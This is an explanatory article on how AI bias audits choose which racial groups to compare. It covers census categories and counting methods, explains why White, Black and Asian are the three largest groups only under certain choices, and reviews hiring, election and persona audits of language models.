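# How racial groups are chosen for AI bias audits: US census shares, the White, Black and Asian selection, and who is left out

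## What a bias audit compares, and the US racial categories it borrows

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Auditors testing for racial bias have to choose which groups to compare, and in the United States they tend to choose from the federal census categories. Many test only a few of the larger groups, often White, Black and Asian people, sometimes adding Hispanic people.

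Bias audits often study hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) act as hiring managers. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. Only their first and last names differed, with one candidate's distinctive of Black Americans and the other's distinctive of White Americans. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

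The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. Of the 24,024 pairs of candidates, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. In the remaining pairs, both candidates got the same answer. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, two did so marginally, and for four the gap was too small to tell from zero. The audit gives no information about Asian, Hispanic or Native American applicants, because none of the invented candidates had names associated with those groups.

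### Rates and disparities

Gao and colleagues compared selection rates, the share of each group's members whom the system picks, approves or passes to the next stage. An error rate is the share for whom the system gets the answer wrong. An auditor can calculate it only when someone knows the right answer, and nobody does for an invented job candidate. It is easier to calculate for votes, because surveys record them. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models the profiles of real American survey respondents, had the models predict each person's presidential vote, and checked the predictions against the votes the respondents had reported. For the 2020 election, both models were right about 85 per cent of the time, an overall error rate of about 15 per cent. To audit the models for bias, the researchers measured how inaccurate the predictions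 were for each group.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year, and the audit relies on selection rates. Perhaps the most sympathetic reading of that choice comes from *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which points out that an auditor can compare selection rates on a live system without knowing who deserved the job. The same paper warns that equal selection rates do not show that the tool judges qualifications accurately.

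A disparity is the gap between two groups' rates, and it can be expressed in two ways. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gives an example with made-up figures. The table below adds a column to that example showing the gap in percentage points between each group's selection rate and that of White applicants, which is the highest. Every row except "Hispanic or Latino" covers non-Hispanic applicants only.

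| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Points below White | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 2 | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 3 | 0.95 |
| Two or More Races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 7 | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 8 | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 8 | 0.85 |
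| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 8 | 0.84 |

For Black applicants the disparity is 8 percentage points as a difference (52 minus 44) and 0.84 as a ratio (170/390 divided by 412/797). This ratio is the rule's "impact ratio", a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. US employment law has a rough threshold for it, called the four-fifths rule. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of discrimination tests for AI agents, describes the four-fifths rule as a check on whether any protected group's rate falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The tool in the example passes this check with a ratio of 0.84.

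The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same system. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to about 91 per cent of candidates, so its gap of 2.12 points gives a ratio of about 0.98, well above the legal threshold. Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on field experiments with human employers, including one from 2004 in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. The gap in that experiment was only a little larger, at about 3.2 points, but Black-sounding names drew callbacks only 6.5 per cent of the time, so the ratio was about 0.67.

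The audit by Gao and colleagues is a paired-prompt test, in which the auditor gives a model the same text twice and changes only the signal of group membership, such as a name or a stated race. If the answer changes, the signal caused it. Compliance audits like those in New York use real applicants instead. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, requires data from the tool's actual use and allows test data only where real data are too scarce. It also forbids auditors from using software to guess applicants' race, and says the law requires no particular action if the results look bad. Data on real applicants are better evidence of what happened to people but weaker evidence of the cause, because a gap between groups may reflect differences in qualifications as well as the tool's handling of race.

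The two methods also differ in where the groups come from. In a compliance audit, the recorded groups depend on who applied and which boxes the application form offered. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor invents the candidates, so the data includes only the groups the auditor chose.

### Category scheme and selection rule

Every audit by race involves two choices. The first is the category scheme, the full list of racial or ethnic groups into which people are sorted before testing. The second is the selection rule, which the auditor uses to pick groups from that list to test. Auditors often state both choices in a single phrase, which makes it hard to tell which one left a group out.

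New York's rule separates the scheme from the selection rule. The scheme is the seven categories in the table, which come from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The selection rule is to test all seven, except that the auditor may leave out of the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In DCWP's example, the 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants are 1.6 per cent of the total, so an auditor could drop them from the ratios. The published summary would still have to give their number and selection rate and justify the omission.

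Academic audits are usually less explicit. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The names stood for eight groups, White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, which the researchers say they consider "by convention". The experiment is careful in most other respects, and the researchers ran every prompt twice to measure random variation. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) had already criticized researchers for frequently adopting racial categories with little attention to their history or to whether they suit the test.

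Sometimes no selection rule can include a group, because the classification scheme has no category for it. The 2020 census scheme counts people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, so an auditor who wants to know how a model treats Arab names has to use different categories. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) did this. It put names into 211 short biographies that were otherwise identical and compared five groups: Arab or Middle Eastern, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. Its source of names, built from voter registration records, had columns for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other", but none for Arab. Finding names therefore took much more work than picking them from an existing table. The study used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that related words lie close together, to find the names closest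 to phrases such as "Arab person".

A bias audit can find disparities only among the groups it tests, so finding none among White, Black and Asian people does not rule out disparities for other groups.

In the election study, Qi and colleagues found that both models overestimated the Democratic share of the 2020 vote among Native Americans by about 14 points. The predictions were within 1 point of the truth for Black voters and within 5 for Hispanic voters, so a comparison of only those two groups would have missed the largest racial error. The finding needs some caution because it rests on 89 Native American respondents, the smallest group in the comparison, and because the racial errors varied between elections. In 2016, one of the two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no significant error for any racial group. Qi and colleagues also left out every group with fewer than 30 respondents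 and combined Asian voters with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

### The categories of the 2020 census

Most US audits use racial categories that resemble the federal government's. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the federal categories in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (Directive 15), and the Census Bureau must follow them when it counts the population. According to the Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021), it tested alternative questions in 2015 but had to design the 2020 form around OMB's 1997 rules.

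Those rules name five races, which the Census Bureau's *About the Topic of Race* defines by a person's origins:

- White: the original peoples of Europe, the Middle East or North Africa.
- Black or African American: the Black racial groups of Africa.
- American Indian or Alaska Native: the original peoples of North, Central and South America, for those who keep a tribal affiliation or community attachment.
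- Asian: the original peoples of the Far East, Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent.
- Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander: the original peoples of Hawaii, Guam, Samoa or other Pacific islands.

OMB regards its five racial categories as comprehensive, yet it lets the census offer a sixth, "Some Other Race", with a space to write in an answer. The option was at risk before the 2010 census, but the Census Bureau kept it out of concern that forcing people into OMB's categories would damage the data, according to *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population*. "Some Other Race" and "Two or More Races" are both residual categories, meaning categories for people who fit no named group or more than one. Since 2000, the census form has let people mark more than one race.

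In this scheme, Hispanic origin is separate from race, and a Hispanic person can be of any race. The 2020 form asked about Hispanic origin in its own question, with boxes for Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban and other Hispanic origins. The Census Bureau assigns Hispanic answers to the race question to Some Other Race, so someone who wrote "Cuban", "Thai" and "Filipino" under race was counted as Asian and Some Other Race. Scommegna, writing for the Population Reference Bureau, reports that 37 per cent of Hispanics marked "Some Other Race" in 2010, and that many do not separate race from ethnicity as the government does.

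Auditors rarely treat race and Hispanic ethnicity as separate questions. New York's table combines them into one list, so a Black Hispanic applicant is counted as Hispanic and not as Black. Nghiem and colleagues do much the same with names, though they note in a footnote that other researchers may treat Hispanic as an ethnicity. An audit that uses census labels may therefore sort people differently than the census does.

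The census also relies on self-identification, meaning that people state their own race. The Bureau says that the categories reflect a social definition of race, not a biological one. Self-identification is fairly recent. Scommegna notes that through the 1950 census, census-takers recorded most people's race based on their own observation.

The race a person reports may differ from the race others perceive. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that Puerto Ricans and Dominicans interpreted the race question on the 2010 census in different ways, and that their answers often differed from how other Americans would classify them by appearance. This matters for audits because a résumé screener uses a name, an address, perhaps a list of clubs and languages, and the associations it learned for them in training, rather than the applicant's census answer.

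In 2024, OMB revised Directive 15 to merge the race and ethnicity questions and add a Middle Eastern or North African category (Census Bureau, 2024). Agencies have until March 2027 to submit their plans for adopting the new standard (OMB, 2026), and Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports fears that the 2030 census may not use it at all. An auditor ranking groups by size would use the 2020 census counts, which follow the 1997 categories.

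## How ranking by census share yields White, Black and Asian

The simplest way to choose groups by size is to take the three largest. *Bias of AI-generated content*, a 2024 audit of AI-written news articles, tests White, Black and Asian people on the grounds that they are the three largest groups in the 2020 census and together make up 80 per cent of the population. The 80 per cent is correct (61.6 + 12.4 + 6.0), but Asian people rank fifth in the same count, not third.

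The Census Bureau publishes the 2020 results in several forms, and an auditor can rank groups by any of them:

- One race alone: each person goes into a single category, and everyone who reported more than one race goes into Two or More Races.
- Alone or in combination: a person counts once in every race they reported. Someone who is Black and Asian adds one to each total, so the totals add up to more than the population.
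- Hispanic as a group: Hispanic people of any race form one category, and the race categories cover only everyone else.

The table shows the 2020 figures, with each category's rank in brackets. The figures for race without regard to Hispanic origin come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country*. Those in the last column come from the Bureau's *The Chance That Two People Chosen at Random Are of Different Race* and from *Counting Race*, a Pew Research Center essay by Tian, Lopez and colleagues (2025).

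| Category | One race alone | Alone or in combination | Hispanic as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.6% (1) | 235.4 million (1) | 57.8% (1) |
| Hispanic or Latino | no such category | no such category | 18.7% (2) |
| Black or African American | 12.4% (2) | 46.9 million (3) | 12.1% (3) |
| Two or More Races | 10.2% (3) | included in each race | 4.1% (5) |
| Some Other Race | 8.4% (4) | 49.9 million (2) | under 1% |
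| Asian | 6.0% (5) | 24.0 million (4) | 5.9% (4) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.1% (6) | 9.7 million (5) | under 1% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2% (7) | 1.6 million (6) | under 1% |

When each race is counted alone, the three largest categories are White, Black and Two or More Races. To include Asian people (19.9 million) in the top three, an auditor has to skip both Two or More Races (33.8 million) and Some Other Race (27.9 million). When races are counted alone or in combination, the top three are White, Some Other Race and Black, so the auditor has to skip only Some Other Race. If Hispanic people also count as a group, the top three are White, Hispanic and Black. None of these is a residual category, so skipping residual categories doesn't bring Asian people into the top three.

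White, Black and Asian people are the three largest groups in the 2020 census only if an auditor leaves out residual categories and does not count Hispanic origin as a race. Both choices are easy to defend. The federal rules in force in 2020 treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity. Some Other Race, a residual category, is hardly a group in the ordinary sense. According to *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population*, it includes Brazilians, Guyanese, Cabo Verdeans and people who wrote "multiracial". It is hard to see what name a paired-prompt test could give a "Some Other Race" candidate.

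Of the 61.7 million people in the two residual categories, 46.5 million, or about three quarters, are Hispanic. An auditor who sets Hispanic origin aside because it is not a race, and then drops the residual categories because they are not groups, excludes most Hispanic people both times. Only about 14 million of the 62.1 million Hispanic people are counted as White, Black or Asian, 12.6 million of them as White.

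### Why the census puts so many Hispanic people in Some Other Race

In 2020, 42 per cent of Hispanic people were classified as Some Other Race alone, and 73 per cent as Some Other Race alone or in combination with another race, according to *2020 Modified Age and Race Census (MARC) File* (Jensen, 2025), a presentation by a Census Bureau researcher. The race question has no Hispanic box, so many people write in "Mexican", "Puerto Rican" or just "Hispanic". The Bureau puts these answers in Some Other Race because they don't indicate any of the five federal races. The Bureau cannot abolish the category. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a National Academies review, notes that Congress in 2009 barred spending on census race data that lacked it.

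A change in processing then moved millions more people into Two or More Races. The 2020 form added a space under the White and Black boxes for people to write their origins. The Bureau also read up to 200 characters of each answer and assigned up to six codes, up from 30 characters and two codes in 2010. A person who ticked only White and wrote "Mexican" underneath now counted as White and Some Other Race, and therefore as multiracial. In earlier censuses, someone who ticked only White counted as White alone. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Hispanic people in Two or More Races rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, while the number in White alone fell from 26.7 million to 12.6 million.

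Some of that shift may be real, since people do change how they identify. The National Academies could not separate the causes because the Bureau had not run the same records through both the old and the new coding. But they could compare results from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey, before and after it switched to the new format and coding between 2019 and 2020. In that one year, White alone fell from 72.0 to 62.7 per cent of the population and Two or More Races rose from 3.4 to 11.5 per cent, which is faster than populations change.

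The switch also changed the ranking. In the 2019 survey the order was White (72.0 per cent), Black (12.8), Asian (5.7), Some Other Race (5.0) and Two or More Races (3.4), so White, Black and Asian people were the three largest groups even with the two residual categories included. A year later the Asian share was still 5.7 per cent, but Some Other Race and Two or More Races were both larger.

The new coding also reclassified people who were not Hispanic. A New Yorker who ticked Black and wrote "Guyanese" was counted as Black and Some Other Race, because the federal definitions do not assign Guyanese origin to any race. *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population*, by the city's planning department, estimates that such cases could account for as much as half of the recorded fall of 84,400 in the city's non-Hispanic Black population.

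### The official estimates, which have no Some Other Race

In one current set of official figures, White, Black and Asian are still the three largest racial groups without any adjustment by the auditor. The U.S. Census Bureau's population estimates for July 2025 give White alone 72.3 per cent, Black 13.5, Asian 6.9, Two or More Races 4.9, American Indian and Alaska Native 2.1, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander 0.3. These estimates are more recent than the census and are the best evidence for selecting those three groups.

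Some Other Race is missing because the Bureau reassigns everyone in it first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Modified Age and Race Data From the 2020 Census* (2025) explains that the modified figures match the categories in birth, death and administrative records, which may not include Some Other Race. In the procedure Jensen describes, the Bureau drops Some Other Race for anyone who is also in another race. For anyone in Some Other Race alone, it borrows the race of someone in the same household or, failing that, of a neighbour in the same age group with the same answer on Hispanic origin. Borrowing from neighbours produced implausible age patterns, so the Bureau turned to people's earlier census or survey answers, administrative records and a statistical model.

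This process counts most Hispanic people as White. In the 2025 estimates, White people are 72.3 per cent of the population and non-Hispanic White people are 56.1 per cent. The difference, 16.2 per cent of the population, is people who are Hispanic and White alone, and they make up 79 per cent of all Hispanic people. That share was 20 per cent in the 2020 census and 86 per cent in the July 2024 estimates, for which the Maryland Department of Planning's *Race And Hispanic Origin Population Estimates for the United States and States* lists 58.8 million of 68.1 million Hispanic people as White alone. The drop from 86 to 79 per cent probably reflects a change of method, since the 2025 estimates are the first in which the U.S. Census Bureau used the race detail of the 2020 census.

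This reassignment makes sense for calculating death rates, but it is a poor basis for choosing audit groups because it assigns people a race that many of them did not report. Testing a model on distinctively White names does not test it on distinctively Hispanic ones, whatever race the estimates assign to people with those names. The same table lists Hispanic people separately, at 20.5 per cent, well above the Black and Asian shares.

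### Who falls outside the three groups

How much of the population White, Black and Asian people cover depends on the count as well.

| Count | White, Black and Asian together | People outside the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| One race alone, 2020 | 80.0% | 66 million |
| Alone or in combination, 2020 | 89–90% | 32–36 million |
| Hispanic as a group, 2020 | 75.8% | 80 million |
| Official estimates, July 2025 | 92.7% | 25 million |

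The range in the second row arises because up to 3.7 million multiracial people may have reported only races outside the three.

When Hispanic people count as a group, the 24 per cent left out consists of 62.1 million Hispanic people, 13.5 million non-Hispanic people of two or more races, and between 4 and 5 million others, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. This is probably the most useful of the four figures for an auditor, because the other three depend heavily on how the U.S. Census Bureau codes Hispanic people's answers about race. The Bureau says that counting Hispanic people as one group makes its results less sensitive to those answers. However, it also removes about 1.2 million people who are both Black and Hispanic from the Black total.

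The National Academies report that the 2020 census missed Hispanic people on balance and overcounted Asian people. Hispanic people therefore outnumber Asian people by more than the published figures show, so census errors do not justify selecting White, Black and Asian by population share either.

When Hispanic people count as a group, the three groups that cover the most people are White, Hispanic and Black. They leave out 11.4 per cent of the population, less than half the share that White, Black and Asian leave out. The number of groups is also a choice, and adding Asian people as a fourth group reduces the share left out to 5.5 per cent. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), an audit of a model that predicts people's movements, used the four largest groups in Texas (Hispanic, White, Black and Asian), which cover 96.1 per cent of the state's population.

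The ranking also depends on the place. White people are the largest group in most states, but Hispanic people are the largest in California and New Mexico, Asian people in Hawaii, and Black people in the District of Columbia. In West Virginia, multiracial people are the second-largest group at 4.0 per cent, just ahead of Black people at 3.6. In New York City, whose hiring law requires bias audits, the order is White (30.9 per cent), Hispanic (28.3), Black (20.2) and Asian (15.6). A "three largest" rule applied to the city's population would drop Asian people and keep Hispanic people. An auditor who uses national shares assumes that the system serves the whole country, which may be true of a chatbot but is less likely for a screening tool at a single employer.

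### The ranking under the 2024 federal standard

The 2024 revision of Directive 15, whose rollout the Trump administration has twice delayed, uses a single question that lists Hispanic and Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) alongside the five existing races. People can mark as many of the seven categories as they like. An auditor who adopts this list can no longer leave out Hispanic people because the scheme doesn't count them as a racial category, which removes one of the two decisions behind the selection of White, Black and Asian.

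No census has used the new combined question, so its exact shares are unknown, but the order of the largest groups is fairly predictable. The National Academies report that in two decades of research, ending with a large test in 2015, a combined question left almost no one in the Some Other Race category. In 2020 there were 62.1 million Hispanic people, more than the 46.9 million people who were Black alone or in combination with another race. Hispanic people could lose second place only if the Census Bureau moved more than 20 million of them who also marked a race into a multiracial category. Otherwise the three largest groups would be White, Hispanic and Black, with Asian people fourth.

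MENA people would have a group of their own for the first time. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian and colleagues, 2026), a Pew analysis, estimates that 3.1 million people reported a MENA ancestry in 2024, or 0.9 per cent of the population. Including people identified by their race, birthplace, language or family relationships raises the estimate to 5.2 million, or 1.5 per cent. Even the lower figure exceeds the 2.4 million non-Hispanic people counted as American Indian or Alaska Native alone in the 2024 estimates, though it is far below the 9.7 million people who reported that race alone or in combination in 2020.

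At that size, MENA people would not be selected under a rule that takes the three or even the four largest groups. The 1997 categories count them as White, so an auditor who tests White names can count them as covered without testing any Arab or Iranian names. Under the 2024 categories, the auditor would have to count them as left out.

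## Which groups auditors test and what reasons they give

Few auditors explain why they test the groups they do, and fewer still say that they ranked groups by population. The best evidence comes from a study of the early years of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in algorithms. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined every FAccT paper from 2018 to 2020 whose abstract used a word such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" and whose text mentioned race. They excluded extended abstracts, which have little room for explanations, leaving 60 papers. Abdu read each paper line by line and recorded the racial categories the researchers used and any reason they gave.

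Of the 60 papers, 24 used specific categories. Another 12 treated race as an abstract variable for later users of the method to fill in, and the remaining 24 mentioned race without dividing people into groups. The papers with specific categories used 14 different schemes, which fall into five types:

| Type of scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and White | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
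| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone instead of race | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes.

The eight papers that covered more than two races used nine sets of racial categories in total. All nine sets included Black and White, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. At most two sets could have included Asian but not Hispanic, so White, Black and Asian was not a common selection at FAccT in those years.

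Some researchers changed categories partway through a paper. One team reported results for Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown people, then for the same list without the Asian and Hispanic categories, and then for Black and White people only. It is unclear from the paper whether the second analysis counted Asian and Hispanic people as "Other". Only 3 of the 24 papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other" and one excluded them.

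### Five kinds of reason

Thirteen of the 60 papers gave some reason for their racial categories. Among the 24 papers with specific categories, nine did. Abdu and colleagues sort the reasons into five kinds, and some papers gave more than one:

- Relevance (5 papers): the categories suit the society or the system under study. Borradaile and colleagues (2020), who classified Twitter users, defended their categories as a simplified but reasonable reflection of racial divisions in the United States.
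- Data availability (4 papers): the data came with these categories. Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) treated race and ethnicity as one field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office recorded them that way.
- Technical factors (4 papers): the method works only with a few groups, or small groups make the statistics unreliable. Friedler and colleagues (2019) reduced race to a privileged group and everyone else because some of the algorithms they compared accept only two values.
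- Prior work (4 papers): earlier researchers used the same categories. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) took a six-point scale of skin types from dermatology, and Yang and colleagues (2020) later cited them when they used skin colour in place of race.
- Epistemic concerns (3 papers): the categories are more precise, consistent or reliable than the alternatives. Buolamwini and Gebru also argued that skin type is visually more precise than racial labels, which they considered unstable.

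None of the five reasons is that a category is official or that a group is large, though both ideas appear in how researchers describe race. Twenty-seven of the 60 papers describe racial groups as legally protected, and 17 describe them as majorities and minorities. Abdu and colleagues suggest that the distinction between majority and minority may matter most when a system is unfair because its data contain too few people from a minority. That would be a reason to include small groups in audits.

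### Whether researchers copy the census

Abdu and colleagues found no evidence that researchers in this field defer to the census or to any other common standard, although critics have accused researchers of adopting the racial categories of US law without examining them. None of the 60 papers used the exact categories of the ten-yearly census.

This finding conflicts less with the common belief than it seems to. Abdu and colleagues recorded each paper's final groups, which depend on both the category scheme and the selection rule. Suppose a researcher starts from the federal list, drops Native Americans and Pacific Islanders for lack of data, and adds Hispanic people as if they were a race. The result is not the census scheme, though every label in it comes from the census. In a count of exact matches, this researcher looks the same as one who never looked at the census. Several of the more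 recent audits described below begin with a federal list and then shorten it.

The study also covers only one conference, FAccT, in years before chatbots were widely used, and only the reasons researchers gave in the body of their papers. Abdu and colleagues do not claim their results hold elsewhere, and they note that FAccT has since become more self-critical about racial categories.

### Reviews of research on language models

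For language models, the closest equivalent is *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 211 papers on how these models represent or serve different groups of people. All the papers were online before December 2024. The review covers more than bias audits. About 43 per cent of the papers concern advice, which includes hiring decisions, and 23 per cent use models to simulate people, for instance as survey respondents.

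Only 35 per cent of the papers included what Sen and colleagues call diverse racial groups, meaning they tested Native Americans or Pacific Islanders or explicitly studied people outside the United States. Since 48 papers studied other countries or the whole world, the share that tested Native Americans or Pacific Islanders is probably well below 35 per cent. Every paper in the review that tested Asian or Hispanic people also tested White and Black people, so researchers seem to start with those two groups and then add others.

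Many papers do not name the racial groups they test. Of those that concluded that language models represent racial groups well, 47 per cent did not report which racial categories they had used, compared with 9 per cent of those that concluded the opposite. Readers of these favourable papers cannot tell whether the result applies to Native Americans, or even to Hispanic people. Sen and colleagues suspect that the field overestimates how well models represent people. The gap may also exist partly because the review counts a paper as favourable if it presents a successful method for reducing bias, too, and many such papers define race loosely.

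Researchers who give models invented personas seem no more open about their choices. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and 2025, found that only 35 per cent discussed how representative their personas were. Mickel also finds that AI researchers more generally give little attention to justifying their choice of racial categories.

### Audits that drop groups for lack of data

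In recent audits, the most common reason given for leaving out a group is too little data. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three open language models for neurons, which are small internal units, that respond to cues about race. One of their two datasets has 17,281 sentences from hospital notes, labelled with the five races of the 1997 federal standard. It had no patients labelled Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and only three labelled Native American or Alaska Native, so the researchers kept White, Black and Asian. The labels include no Hispanic category, although one of the paper's examples of an indirect racial cue is a note that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

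For the other dataset, which contains machine-written toxic statements about minorities, Hu and colleagues combined related target groups, such as "latino" and "mexican", and ended up with Asian, Black, Latino and Native American. Only the Asian and Black categories appear in both parts of the paper.

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also compares White, Black and Asian people. The researchers had nine models rate how offensive or polite a text was and compared the scores with those of human raters. On both tasks, the models' scores were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Sun and colleagues chose the three groups because each had enough ratings, and they acknowledge the absence of Hispanic people as a limitation. The shortage of Hispanic raters is odd, because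 the researchers describe the raters as a demographically representative US sample, and Hispanic people outnumber Asian people by about three to one in the 2020 census. Perhaps the dataset recorded ethnicity in a way that left Hispanic raters without a clear category.

*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) used first names to signal race and tested White, Black and Hispanic names, but left out Asian names because too few met its criteria. The names came from a source that sorts them into White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Others", a division that the paper says mainly follows the Census Bureau's definitions. The audit kept only names that occurred more than 1,000 times and whose bearers mostly belonged to one group. The target was 50 names for each combination of race and gender, but fewer than 15 Asian names qualified, and none from "Others" did. Nghiem and colleagues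 included Asian names in their résumé audit, which shows that the obstacle can be overcome.

This is probably the clearest example of auditors starting with census categories and then using a separate rule, the number of usable names, to choose which ones to test.

Some researchers test small groups but leave them out of their conclusions. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) reports results for five groups in a dataset of 7,214 rows that the news organization ProPublica had already examined for racial bias. Only 32 rows concern Asian people and 18 concern Native Americans. The researchers attribute the low accuracy for both groups to these small numbers and base their conclusions about fairness on the African-American, Caucasian and Hispanic groups. Because the paper reports all five groups, readers can at least see how little data there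 is on the smaller two.

### Audits that follow official categories

An auditor may also choose groups because official statistics exist for them. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 US occupations and compared these workers' race and gender with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They limited the comparison to White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers to match the Bureau's data. Unusually, they add that the limits of the analysis reflect which benchmarks exist, not a view about which identities matter.

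Unlike a paired-prompt test, this kind of audit needs a benchmark. Van der Linden and colleagues measured whether each group appears more or less often among invented workers than among real ones, so they needed each group's real share. They found that White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

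*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) uses the same four groups for official statistics on subjects from unemployment to cancer. Its Asian category also includes Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who are a separate category in the 1997 federal standard. "Asian" can therefore cover different people in two audits that appear to test the same groups.

*The Biased Samaritan* (Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues, 2025) had ten models estimate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how likely a person was to help someone in need. Some prompts said only "a person", while others gave a race, gender or age. The paper makes the most direct appeal to the census, stating that its racial groups are those used by the Census Bureau. It lists six: White, African American, Asian, Latino, Pacific Islander and American Indian. It gives no other reason for the choice. Unlike this list, the census includes Some Other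 Race and does not count Latino as a race.

Fagan and colleagues report scores for only five of the six groups, leaving out Latino people, whom they seem never to have tested. Their 1,133 prompts about race equal 103 scenarios multiplied by 11 wordings, which is two wordings for each of five groups plus the neutral "person".

Even so, the audit shows that a longer list can reveal differences a shorter one might miss. Native Hawaiians, the smallest group in the test, scored highest in nine of the ten models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, rated them 12.5 points more likely to help than a person of unstated race, compared with 5.6 points for White people.

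### Audits by AI companies

In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tested how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers, using names associated with Black, Asian, Hispanic and White people. The study covered six language models and 66 tasks, far more tasks than most academic audits, but it used the same groups as van der Linden and colleagues. OpenAI lists the restriction to four races and ethnicities among the study's limitations, along with its focus on English and on two genders.

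Researchers at TikTok (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared skin tones instead of races when they audited nine image generators in *INFELM*. They divided a ten-point scale of skin tones into five bands and measured how often each band appeared in images for prompts such as "a doctor" or "a thief". They used federal racial categories only to generate a varied set of faces for training the software that classifies skin tone.

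For that purpose, Jin and colleagues started with the five races of the 1997 standard and added South Asian, which the standard includes in Asian. They also replaced "White" with "European", which leaves no obvious place for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. They say they relied on the federal list because it ensures a basic level of diversity and because the image generator recognizes the labels. They write that, because of the limitations of racial categories, they did not use them in any other way. But some of the audit's prompts also specify race, such as "a black CEO" or "an Asian firefighter", and the researchers then use skin tone to judge whether the image matches the request.

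In the TikTok audit, Jin and colleagues assume that every group should appear equally often, whatever its share of the population. They mention official statistics as a possible benchmark but don't use them. With five bands, each should make up 20 per cent of the images, and the researchers call a model biased if a band's share differs from that by more than 4 percentage points.

### How often auditors give size as the reason

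The table shows which groups have results in the recent audits that compare races. It leaves out the TikTok audit, which compares skin tones, and has two rows for Hu and colleagues because their two datasets led to different lists of groups.

| Audit | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Native American | Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, hospital notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
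| Hu and colleagues, toxic statements | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* | Yes | Yes | Set aside | Yes | Set aside | – |
| van der Linden and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
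| *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Within Asian |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fagan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

These audits vary as much as the FAccT papers did, though they are not a random sample. Black people are the only group in every row. Hispanic people are missing from three rows, and Pacific Islanders have a separate result in only one.

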